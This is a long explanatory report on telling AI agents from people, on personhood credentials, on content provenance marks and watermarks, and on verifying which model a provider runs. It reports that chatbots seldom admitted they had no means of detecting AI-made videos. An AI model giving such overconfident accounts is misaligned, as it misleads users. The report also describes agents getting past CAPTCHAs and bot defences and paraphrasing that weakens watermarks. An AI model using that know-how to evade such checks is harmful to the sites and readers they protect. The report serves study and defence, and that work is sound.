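In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and write in a forum. Using behaviour alone, their classifier scored above 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. They then trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third. When the third task was flight booking, the score fell to 0.63, but adding browser details raised it to 0.97. On the same website, Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, which was already in Cloudflare's directory of verified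 bots.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, classified visits with 99.3 percent accuracy by combining network and browser data. Yet two of their six agents got past every defence the team installed, including CAPTCHAs. The agents left traces in the data, but the defences that websites commonly use didn't act on them. The accuracy figure is also weak evidence of how well the method would classify ordinary visitors, because all the human visits came from two of the researchers' own computers.

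A site often has to decide whether a visitor is a person before the visit is over. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on six agents, three older crawlers and 30 people. It identified every agent and every person correctly from complete visits, but after three requests it scored only a little over 0.6 on the study's combined measure.

Thirty people are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 10 percent of people would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistake on 30 of them. At a shop with 100,000 human visitors a day, even a 1 percent rate would mean turning away or delaying 1,000 of them. None of the teams tested its classifier against an agent whose builder had studied that classifier. Kang and colleagues left that test for later work and warn that accuracy may decline as agents change.

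A service that recognises an agent must still decide what to do with it. The telephone company in Cequence's data let a disguised agent continue because it was carrying out tasks for customers. If the traces look human, the site still can't tell whether the same person opened 500 other accounts.

### A credential for being a person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose to count people instead of testing them. They rely on two things that they say AI can't do: pass for a person offline, and break good cryptography. A *personhood credential* would work like this:

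1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, by appearing in person or showing a document that once required it. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then puts one on their phone.
2. The person opens an account with an online service, which asks for proof of personhood.
3. The phone replies with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. The statement is that the phone holds a valid credential from an issuer the service accepts.
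4. The phone also supplies a pseudonym that is unique to that service. If the same person tries to open a second account there, the same pseudonym comes up and the service can refuse.
5. From time to time the credential expires or the holder has to confirm that it is still theirs, which limits the use of stolen and sold credentials.

One way to make the pseudonym is to hash a secret number in the credential together with the service's name. A forum then gets the same result every time, a shop gets an unrelated one, and neither can work back to the secret. The zero-knowledge proof confirms that the phone did the calculation correctly. Even if the forum, the shop and the issuer pooled their records, the pseudonyms wouldn't help them tell that they were dealing with the same person.

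Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. If a forum accepts three issuers, someone who enrols with all of them can open three accounts. They accept this looser limit because a single issuer could shut a person out of every service that requires a credential.

Porcelli describes how Europeans might get something similar. EU law requires each member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet, an app that holds identity data issued by the state. In Porcelli's design, a person shows this data once to an issuer and receives a limited supply of digital tokens. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognise them when the person later uses one on a website. The token shows the website only that someone with a valid identity vouches for the visitor. But the design can't yet reliably count people, because the current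 wallet specifications don't support the limit of one pseudonym per person, and someone with several wallets could have several pseudonyms.

### Who is typing

A personhood credential limits how many accounts a person can open because the issuer gives each person only one credential, but nothing in the process checks who uses an account after enrolment. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who verifies a dating profile and then hands it to an AI agent to run a romance scam. They reply that a scammer with one profile will find fewer victims than a scammer with hundreds, and that a service can ban the person for good. They also see a use for handing accounts over, since a credential could show that an AI assistant is working for a real person. None of this helps an exam board, which needs to know who is using the account during the exam.

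People can also rent out their credentials. Idena, a blockchain project, verified its members by having them all take a test at the same time. Porcelli cites research showing that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 percent of the accounts, often by paying members for access to their keys. Porcelli also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median of $25.

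If renting a credential costs $25, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $250,000, which would ruin most spam businesses. But the 52 false answers in Westwood's calculation would cost $1,300 instead of $2.60, which a campaign that wanted to move a national poll could easily afford. Credentials should therefore work best against abuse that needs a great many accounts and earns little from each, and offer much less protection where a few dozen fake accounts are enough.

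### World ID and the regulators

The best-known working system is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and the system checks that the person hasn't enrolled before. Porcelli reports that World says it has verified about 18 million people, roughly 0.2 percent of the world's population.

World has also worked on the lending problem. *BioBind* (2026), which compares ways of tying biometric checks to credentials, describes a face check that runs on the user's phone and a design, still in draft as of October 2026, that would do the matching on a protected cloud server. A check like this makes renting harder because the original holder has to be present for it, but a minute later they can still hand the phone to someone else or the account to an agent.

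Several authorities have objected to how World gathers its data:

- Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found in May 2024 that collecting face and iris images was unnecessary and excessive, and ordered World to stop.
- South Korea's data protection regulator fined the organisations behind it about 1.1 billion won in September 2024.
- Bavaria's regulator ordered it in December 2024 to set up a deletion procedure that complied with EU law.
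- Brazil's regulator barred it in January 2025 from paying people for scans, since money could distort their consent.
- Kenya's High Court ordered it in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

World says it doesn't keep the images, and splits the codes derived from them among separate organisations so that none can read them alone. It appealed the Bavarian order. Adler and colleagues note that some governments had already lifted earlier restrictions by 2024. The complaints were about consent, necessity and deletion, which a better proof of uniqueness wouldn't fix. None of these decisions found that World had counted people wrongly.

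### Whether verified people behave better

Personhood credentials are too new for there to be good evidence on how they affect conduct, but there is some evidence from older checks. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), the economists Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with reviews on Expedia, where only people who had booked a stay through the site could post.

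Mayzlin and colleagues couldn't tell which individual hotel reviews were fake, so they compared reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could. A hotel gains most from a bad review of a close competitor, and a small independent owner has more to gain from cheating, and less to lose if caught, than a large chain. If people were faking reviews, the gap between the two sites should be widest around small independents, and it was. The researchers estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner, out of roughly 120 reviews. A hotel next door to such an independent had about six more fake negative ones than a hotel with no close neighbour. The two sites may attract different guests, but that wouldn't easily explain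 why the gap depends on who owns the hotel next door.

This is good evidence that restricting who can post reduces fakery. However, Expedia checked that someone had paid for a room, not that each reviewer was a different person. Every fake review therefore cost about as much as a night's stay, and that cost may explain most of the reduction.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities, usually with their national registration numbers, before letting them post comments. The communications regulator reported that malicious comments fell from 13.9 percent of the total in 2007 to 13.0 percent in 2008. There was no comparison group, so even that small drop may have had other causes. In July 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users, in a country of 50 million, from the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court unanimously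 struck down the rule in August 2012. It found no clear public benefit to justify the restriction on speech, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites.

The Korean rule was meant to reduce insults, but many people will insult others under their own names. Fake reviews depend on pretending to be someone else, which a check on who is posting can directly prevent. The Korean result is therefore weak evidence against using credentials to limit fake accounts, though it does give reason to doubt that credentials would make people more civil.

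A verified label can also mislead if the check behind it is weak. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because anyone could buy the platform's blue "verified" badge without X meaningfully checking who they were. The Commission said EU law doesn't require platforms to verify users but forbids them to claim falsely that they have. A subscription fee may well deter some people who would otherwise run thousands of accounts, much as the price of a room did at Expedia. X's mistake was to give subscribers a badge that other users would take as a sign that X had checked the subscriber's identity.

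### Exclusion, leaks and lost anonymity

Any check on people will exclude some who have done nothing wrong. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that around 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Porcelli's design would exclude anyone without an EU wallet or a device to run it on. Adler and colleagues say that some issuers could accept other evidence to reach people whom present systems leave out. They also suggest that services ask for a credential only for extra features, so that people without one can still use the basic service.

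That second reply may fail if credentials become common. Adler and colleagues count it as an advantage that an AI agent with no verified person behind it would start to look suspicious, since trustworthy owners would have good reason to verify theirs. They also list as a risk that readers might become suspicious of people without credentials and dismiss what they write as disinformation. These people could therefore be ignored even on a service that keeps the credential optional.

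The risk of leaks is the best argument for using personhood credentials instead of ordinary identity checks. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the government IDs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. With a personhood credential, Discord would have received only a proof and a pseudonym, with no documents to steal. The issuer would still be a target, but one well-guarded issuer is easier to inspect than hundreds of websites and their contractors.

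The mathematics protects anonymity less completely than the designs suggest. Porcelli points out that the issuer sees when a person collects new tokens, so an issuer that shared records with a website could narrow down who had visited at that moment. Collecting tokens well in advance reduces this risk. Websites can also still track people by network address. A state that issues the underlying identity can revoke it, which stops the holder from getting more tokens. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials.

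A police tip line that asked for a credential would still lose some witnesses if they did not believe the credential protected their anonymity. The check also would not have kept out the false Philadelphia tip if an Anthropic employee had lent the test agent a credential.

### A trial of credentials against deposits

A large second-hand marketplace would be a good place to test whether personhood credentials are worth these drawbacks, because fraud victims there complain. Researchers would randomly assign towns to one of three rules for new sellers. The first group would face only the marketplace's existing checks, and the second would also need a personhood credential. The third would instead pay a deposit of about $25, refunded after a few months without a proven complaint. The deposit is included because the hotel study couldn't separate the effect of knowing who someone is from the effect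 of making them pay.

The researchers would count the money buyers lost and the number of sellers who gave up while signing up, and would ask a sample of those sellers why they quit. If 4 in 1,000 new sellers cheated under the existing checks and 2 in 1,000 did with credentials, the researchers would need about 12,000 new sellers in each group to detect the difference reliably, and more because sellers in the same town resemble each other. The study should run for at least two years, since a rental market for credentials takes time to develop, and should track the advertised rental price.

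If the deposit cut fraud as much as the credential did, the marketplace could do without identity checks and look for ways to help sellers who can't afford $25. If the credential cut fraud clearly more, and kept doing so once people could rent one, that would be the first solid evidence that counting people is worth the burden on those who can't or won't be counted.

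## Do origin marks on images, video and text reach the reader?

Honest people share fake pictures too, so confirming that a real person runs an account does little to show whether its pictures are real. AI companies and camera makers have therefore begun to attach evidence of origin to the content itself, mostly as signed provenance records and watermarks. Either kind helps readers only if it is still present when the file reaches their screens.

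### What a provenance record contains

Most provenance records follow a standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A C2PA record has three parts:

1. statements about the file, such as which camera or program made it, when, whether AI generated it and how someone edited it
2. a hash of the picture or video, which ties the statements to this particular file
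3. a digital signature by the maker of the camera or software, covering both the statements and the hash.

A program can check the hash and signature to see whether the picture has changed since it was signed. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed record that contains the old one, so a newspaper can trace a photograph back to the camera.

Readers see a simplified version of the origin record. On LinkedIn, a "CR" badge opens a panel showing whether AI was used, the software or camera, the creation date and the organisation that issued the record, according to CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*. The panel can't show whether the caption is true or whether someone staged the scene. The record is also only as reliable as the device that signed it. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a user showed that one of its cameras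 could sign an image it had not captured.

Platforms usually compress uploaded files, which changes the hash, so the original record no longer matches the file. A platform that wants to keep the evidence has to check the record on arrival and sign a new one. If it drops the record, the picture looks the same, but the reader loses the date, the editing history and the signer's name, and can't distinguish the file from one that never had a record. The platform may still have read the record first and added its own label, but then the reader has to trust the platform that the label is accurate.

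### How a text watermark works

Text copied out of a chatbot loses any record attached to it, so a mark on text has to be in the words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland, describes the best-known method. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of likely candidates. Before each choice, the software uses a key and the preceding word to mark a random part of the vocabulary, say half, and makes the model more likely to choose marked words. The marked half changes with every word, so the reader notices nothing.

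Someone with the key can count the marked words. In a text of 200 words, chance alone would produce about 100, with a typical spread of √(200 × ½ × ½), or √50. If 130 are marked, the score is

(130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

About one in 75,000 unwatermarked texts of this length would contain at least 130 marked words by chance. That count is strong evidence that a single essay is watermarked, but a service that received 10 million human-written posts of this length a day would wrongly flag about 130 of them.

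The mark is harder to detect in short text. A 25-word message with almost the same share of marked words, 16 of 25, scores only 1.4, and a score that high or higher occurs by chance about one time in nine. The method also works poorly when the model has little choice of words, as in a list of dates.

Editing weakens the signal because replacement words are marked only by chance. In a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after people thoroughly paraphrased a text, the detector needed about 800 words or word parts on average to recognise it, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Image watermarks can be sturdier. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Pierre Fernandez and colleagues reported detecting theirs in more than 90 percent of images cropped to a tenth of their original size, with fewer than one false alarm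 in a million. Both teams tested their own methods.

Google runs the largest known system, SynthID, which covers text, images, audio and video. Its text version picks words differently from Kirchenbauer's, but both detectors look for a pattern too regular to be chance. Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that users rated chatbot responses about equally with and without the watermark, in a comparison of nearly 20 million responses.

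Anyone with the public key can check a C2PA signature, but checking a watermark usually requires a detector that its owner controls. Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026. The detector covers four companies and bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Readers can therefore use it to check a single suspicious picture, but it doesn't let researchers screen a whole feed.

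### Marked files on real platforms

In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight large platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to find out, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. The test used only one video, but the results suggest that removing the record was normal practice.

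Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same autumn. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

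Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Every platform had improved except Instagram, which labelled 15 of 105 images.

The platforms were only partly responsible for the gaps. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, reported in *AI disclosure on social media* that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item made with OpenAI's tools. Meta, however, didn't appear to attach C2PA records to the output of its own AI website, although it helps to run C2PA. The OpenAI results show that labelling can work when the generator marks its output and the platform looks for the mark.

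These audits probably overstate how often readers see a label on AI content in general, because Indicator used tools from three large companies that had promised to mark their output. The research group AI Forensics looked at AI imagery that appeared in search results and found labels on about half of it on TikTok and 23 percent on Instagram, though the Instagram figure rests on only 13 posts. Some of the labels may have come from creators disclosing their use of AI, which platforms have largely relied on them to do. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes an unlabeled TikTok video with a fake voice-over of President Trump berating his cabinet, which more than 3 million people watched within days.

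YouTube has since made its labels more prominent and begun to label some photorealistic AI videos that creators hadn't disclosed, according to *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026). No published audit has yet measured the effect of these changes.

Readers who try to check content themselves don't have much more success. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose tools generate AI content. Seven companies didn't appear to have one, and only one of the detectors they found recognised all the images from its own company's tool, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*.

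Asking a chatbot whether a video is AI-made is riskier still. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, showed three chatbots videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. With Sora's visible watermark intact, Grok failed to identify 30 percent of the videos as AI-made and ChatGPT 7.5 percent, while Gemini identified them all. Without the visible watermark, ChatGPT failed on 92 percent. The chatbots seldom stated that they had no means of detecting AI content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5 percent of the tests, Gemini in 10 percent and Grok in 13 percent.

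### Who has to mark and who has to show

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed Article 14, on human oversight. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to ensure that their output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. In July the EU gave providers of tools already on the market four more months to comply with this duty, an extension that ended on 2 December.

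| Who | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Company that provides a generative AI tool | Mark the output and make it detectable |
| Business or public body that uses the tool | Visibly label deepfakes, and text on matters of public interest that no editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for |
| Private person who uses it for non-professional purposes | None |
| Platform that only hosts other people's content | None |

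The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must be able to notice the label without special tools, so a hidden mark doesn't satisfy the second duty. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The last two rows leave a large gap. If someone makes a deepfake of a politician as a hobby and posts it, the tool's provider has to mark the file, but Article 50 doesn't require anyone to show that mark to viewers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say only that platforms are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks. They do say that detection must tell people where the content came from by "first exposure", but they interpret this as the moment someone decides to check. They count detection as robust if it works after both common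 alterations and deliberate attacks, but they set no minimum detection rate.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out the technical details. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, and Indicator counts 82 signatories to the part for AI providers. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that these providers generally have to use several kinds of mark together, because no single technique is enough. The two main kinds are an invisible watermark and signed metadata, for which IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only suitable technology.

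Signatories also promise to offer free detection and to keep existing marks when their tools transform someone else's file. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors work together, so that people no longer have to try each company's in turn. This would also help with accuracy. If a reader ran 13 detectors, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a genuine photograph would have about a 12 percent chance of setting off at least one.

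California goes further than the EU in regulating platforms. From 1 January 2027, Assembly Bill 853 will require large platforms to show users the provenance data they detect in content, and will forbid them from knowingly removing that data where keeping it is technically feasible.

### What labels do to belief

Even a label that reaches the reader may not have the intended effect. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When a headline was labelled as AI-generated, people thought it less accurate and were less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. People mostly assumed the AI label meant no human had been involved.

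Labels seem less effective at reducing persuasion. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies and told some of them that AI was the author. Nearly all of those people believed the label, but the arguments shifted their opinions about as much as they shifted everyone else's. In experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026), a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime often influenced viewers' judgement of guilt even when they accepted a warning that it was fake.

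People may also take a missing label as a sign that something is genuine. Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. Labels on AI images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them, as regulators hope, but also less likely to believe true ones. Labelling also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real, unlabelled photographs.

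An older experiment on fact-checkers' warnings suggests how large such a side effect could be. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that people would consider sharing 29.8 percent of false headlines when there were no warnings. When some headlines carried warnings, people would consider sharing 16.1 percent of the false ones with a warning and 36.2 percent of those without. If those rates held however many headlines carried warnings, people would still consider sharing 29.5 percent of false headlines when a third had warnings, and 22.8 percent when two-thirds did. AI labels are weaker than warnings of falsehood and may have a weaker side effect too, so these figures don't apply to them directly. But they suggest that a platform that labels only a third of its AI content could gain very little from it.

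Pennycook and colleagues reduced the side effect by also marking true headlines as verified. The equivalent for photographs would be a badge on those with a valid camera record. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns that marking content as genuine also creates false confidence. Nikon's suspended service and the browser padlock are reasons to take this warning seriously.

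### What a missing mark shows

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-made, and the platform labels a third of those and no real photographs. Of the 900 unlabelled pictures, 200, or 22 percent, are AI-made. The share across the whole feed is 30 percent, so a missing label is only weak evidence that a picture is real. If the platform labelled 95 percent of the AI-made pictures, only 15 of the 715 unlabelled ones, or 2 percent, would be AI-made, and a missing label would be useful evidence.

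That calculation assumes that deceptive pictures are as likely to have a mark as harmless ones, which is probably false because someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark. A missing mark is more informative when a picture is attributed to a particular source. If a news agency signs every photograph it publishes and a website preserves the records, an unsigned picture credited to the agency on that site is suspect. Neither condition holds on most platforms today, so a picture without a record may be a fake, an ordinary phone photograph or a signed one that lost its record when it was uploaded.

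### An audit to repeat every quarter

Indicator's two audits are the best starting point for testing whether origin marks work, but a conclusive audit would need more. Testers would post the same mix of files every three months, some untouched and some after ordinary cropping and compression. They would record separately whether the generator had marked each file, whether the mark survived the upload and whether a viewer saw a label, so that each failure could be traced to the company responsible. They would also post genuine photographs to count false labels. About 180 AI-made items per platform would usually be enough to detect a rise from 67 to 80 percent.

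Viewing the same posts in California and in Europe would show whether a legal duty on platforms makes a difference. If Californians begin to see labels in 2027 that Europeans don't, the EU's decision to only encourage platforms to show them will look like a mistake.

However, the planted files come from tools the testers chose, so the audit also needs a sample of fakes that really circulated. Each quarter, testers could take the 200 most-viewed AI fakes that fact-checkers had confirmed and count how many had reached viewers with a label before the fact-check appeared. Platforms might label 95 percent of the planted files but almost none of these fakes, in which case origin marks would work well for informing people about content whose makers had nothing to hide but would do little against deception.

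## Can a system's conduct be proved or limited in advance?

An origin mark can show which company's tool made a picture, but not how a service handles a request. The user of a hosted model has to trust the provider about which model wrote the text and who else could read the exchange. Hardware reports, mathematical proofs and statistical tests can each check part of what the provider says. A service can also limit what any program can do without verifying how that program behaves.

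### Hardware that reports what it has loaded

The best-known use of attestation is on the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. Apple publishes each version of the server software and enters its hash in a public log, from which nobody can remove it unnoticed.
2. When a server starts, its hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the result.
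3. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the same hash in the log.
4. If the hash is there, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers with matching software can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The phone only checks a signature and compares hashes, so each request needs very little extra computation. Apple also rules out special access that would let its engineers bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage. With such access, staff could read requests even when the hashes matched.

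The user still has to trust the hardware. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's ability to protect its secrets. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protections of its H100 chip. This exclusion matters because the company running the servers has physical access to them. Researchers have broken some attestation hardware.

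Even sound hardware only identifies the program it loaded, and someone has to study that program to learn what it does. Apple publishes its software so that researchers can study it. If a company attests to a program that no outsider has read, users learn little more than that the program has not changed.

### Proving that a model produced an answer

A provider can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a particular model produced an answer, without relying on trusted hardware. It first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output. For each request, it then produces a proof that those weights led to the answer. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without seeing the weights.

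Most of the calculation consists of very long sums of products. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe the usual way to check them, a method called sumcheck. Suppose a prover claims that the values of 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy* add up to 11 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. A checker could simply add 0, 2, 3 and 6, but a model's sums have far too many terms for that. The checker can do this instead:

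1. The prover adds up the two cases for *y* and sends the result, 5*x* + 3. The checker tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they make 11.
2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, say 4, which turns 5*x* + 3 into 23. The prover fixes *x* at 4 in the original formula and sends what remains, 7*y* + 8. For *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 this gives 8 and 15, which make 23.
3. The checker picks a random value for *y*, say 5, and gets 43 from 7*y* + 8. It then works out the original formula once, at *x* = 4 and *y* = 5, and also gets 43.

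A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false line in the first step, such as 6*x* + 3. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random *x* from an enormous range almost certainly gives a wrong value, which the prover then has to defend in the next step. The final calculation shows that the claim is false. Each step halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 steps. In practice, software derives the random numbers by hashing the proof so far, so the checker doesn't have to be online.

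The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the model, which makes proofs slow. Xia and colleagues report that an older system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 *tokens* (words or parts of words) by a model with 13 billion weights. Some recent systems still handle only small models. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) projects that a proof for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, would take about 14 minutes.

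The largest model whose inference has been proved so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, the system that handles this model, in November. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, more than 40 times as fast per token as zkLLM, though it runs on a newer chip and reaches that speed only by proving many requests together.

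MoonMath.ai's Sable handles smaller models but much longer texts, according to Solberg (2026), *Sable*. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
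| Speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens a second | about 44 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overhead ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable has lower overhead. Both systems need far more computing resources than signatures. Producing a FlashProve proof of 1,024 tokens for each of the imaginary service's 10 million daily actions would take about 1,070 H100s running around the clock. The proofs would take up 188 terabytes a day, and checking them would keep about 2,400 processor threads busy.

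The proofs also arrive too late to stop most actions. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 17.41 tokens a second for a single request, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens. At full speed, 24 requests finish together after nearly four minutes. That delay is acceptable for an auditor checking a sample of last week's answers, but too long for a shop with a customer at the checkout.

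### What the proofs leave out

According to Solberg, whose company makes the competing system Sable, a FlashProve proof by default confirms only the one token that follows a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that most chatbots make between likely words, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, so a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

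Sable and FlashProve both produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the usual decimal arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. This substitution changes the output. When both versions pick their most likely next token, Sable's version of a 32-billion-weight model disagrees with the original in 13.7 percent of positions. FlashProve's disagrees in 6.8 or 9.4 percent, depending on the text. Sable's versions of newer models scored less than two points below the originals on two standard benchmarks. But a single different word can change everything after it, and a provider that wants to prove its replies has to generate them with the whole-number version.

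Song considers this the main defect of such systems and proposes checking what providers actually run. The provider would serve its model as usual, commit to a record of the calculation, and then prove that a random sample of the record is correct, allowing for rounding. If half the work in the record were wrong, the chance that 105 random checks would all miss it would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The chance of evading detection would remain small even if a provider made an astronomical number of attempts.

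At Song's default setting, the guarantee covers only providers that get at least half of the work wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. Even at a lower security setting, Song's prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion weights, so Song has not yet shown that the design is practical for large models.

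Other researchers have turned to sampling too. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports only a single test run, on a model with 70 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reduces the provider's work much further. The provider fingerprints the whole calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the model. zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the full calculation for the same model. The lighter check also reveals the weights on that path, which the owner of a closed model might not accept.

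Automated agents create further gaps because they run a model many times and act on what they read between runs. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that existing proofs cover only a single run of the model. A dishonest provider could prove every run and still invent the search results the agent received. Proofs could be extended to tools the provider operates, but Song's design, for example, does not cover whether a tool's answer is true.

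### Testing a provider from its answers

Outsiders can sometimes check which model a provider is running, without its cooperation, by comparing its answers with those of the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls running a different model "model substitution" and notes that it may be unintentional. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family. An auditor can't detect a substitution from one answer, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

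Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed an early test in 2024. An auditor sends the provider a set of prompts, runs the same prompts on a trusted copy of the model and measures how similar the answers are. Suppose two of the provider's answers to a prompt match at 40 percent of positions on average, and so do two from the trusted copy. If an answer from the provider and one from the copy also match at 40 percent, the two sources look the same. If they match at only 30 percent, the score is

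0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2

The auditor then shuffles the labels many times to see how often chance would produce a score that high. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave a different mix of answers from the weights Meta released. This doesn't prove that the 11 cheated, since a compressed copy of the model or an unusual setting can also change the mix of answers.

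*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test for whether a provider has substituted a different model for the one it claims to offer. The auditor needs only one answer per prompt from the provider, which is ranked among many answers from a trusted copy of the claimed model. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly if the provider is honest, but may cluster if it is using a substitute. In the paper's experiments, the test detected substitution more reliably than earlier methods, including when only some of the answers came from the substitute.

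Honest providers also differ from each other, because they choose how adventurous the model's wording is and may add instructions of their own. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this. The auditor runs each answer through a trusted copy and measures how surprising its words are to that model:

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / typical spread

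The auditor first adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, since this probably comes from the provider's settings, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 1 in 740 answers from the right model would score that high, an average of less than one per batch of 200. If the provider used another model for a tenth of its requests, about 20 answers in a batch that size would come from the other model.

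TokenRhythm tried this on 26 apparently honest services, and none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 percent. When a provider swapped 10 percent of its answers, the test caught it with 200 requests at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. TokenRhythm also adapted the two older tests to allow for the same honest differences. They caught no such providers in the settings where it compared them, though their inventors might have adapted them better.

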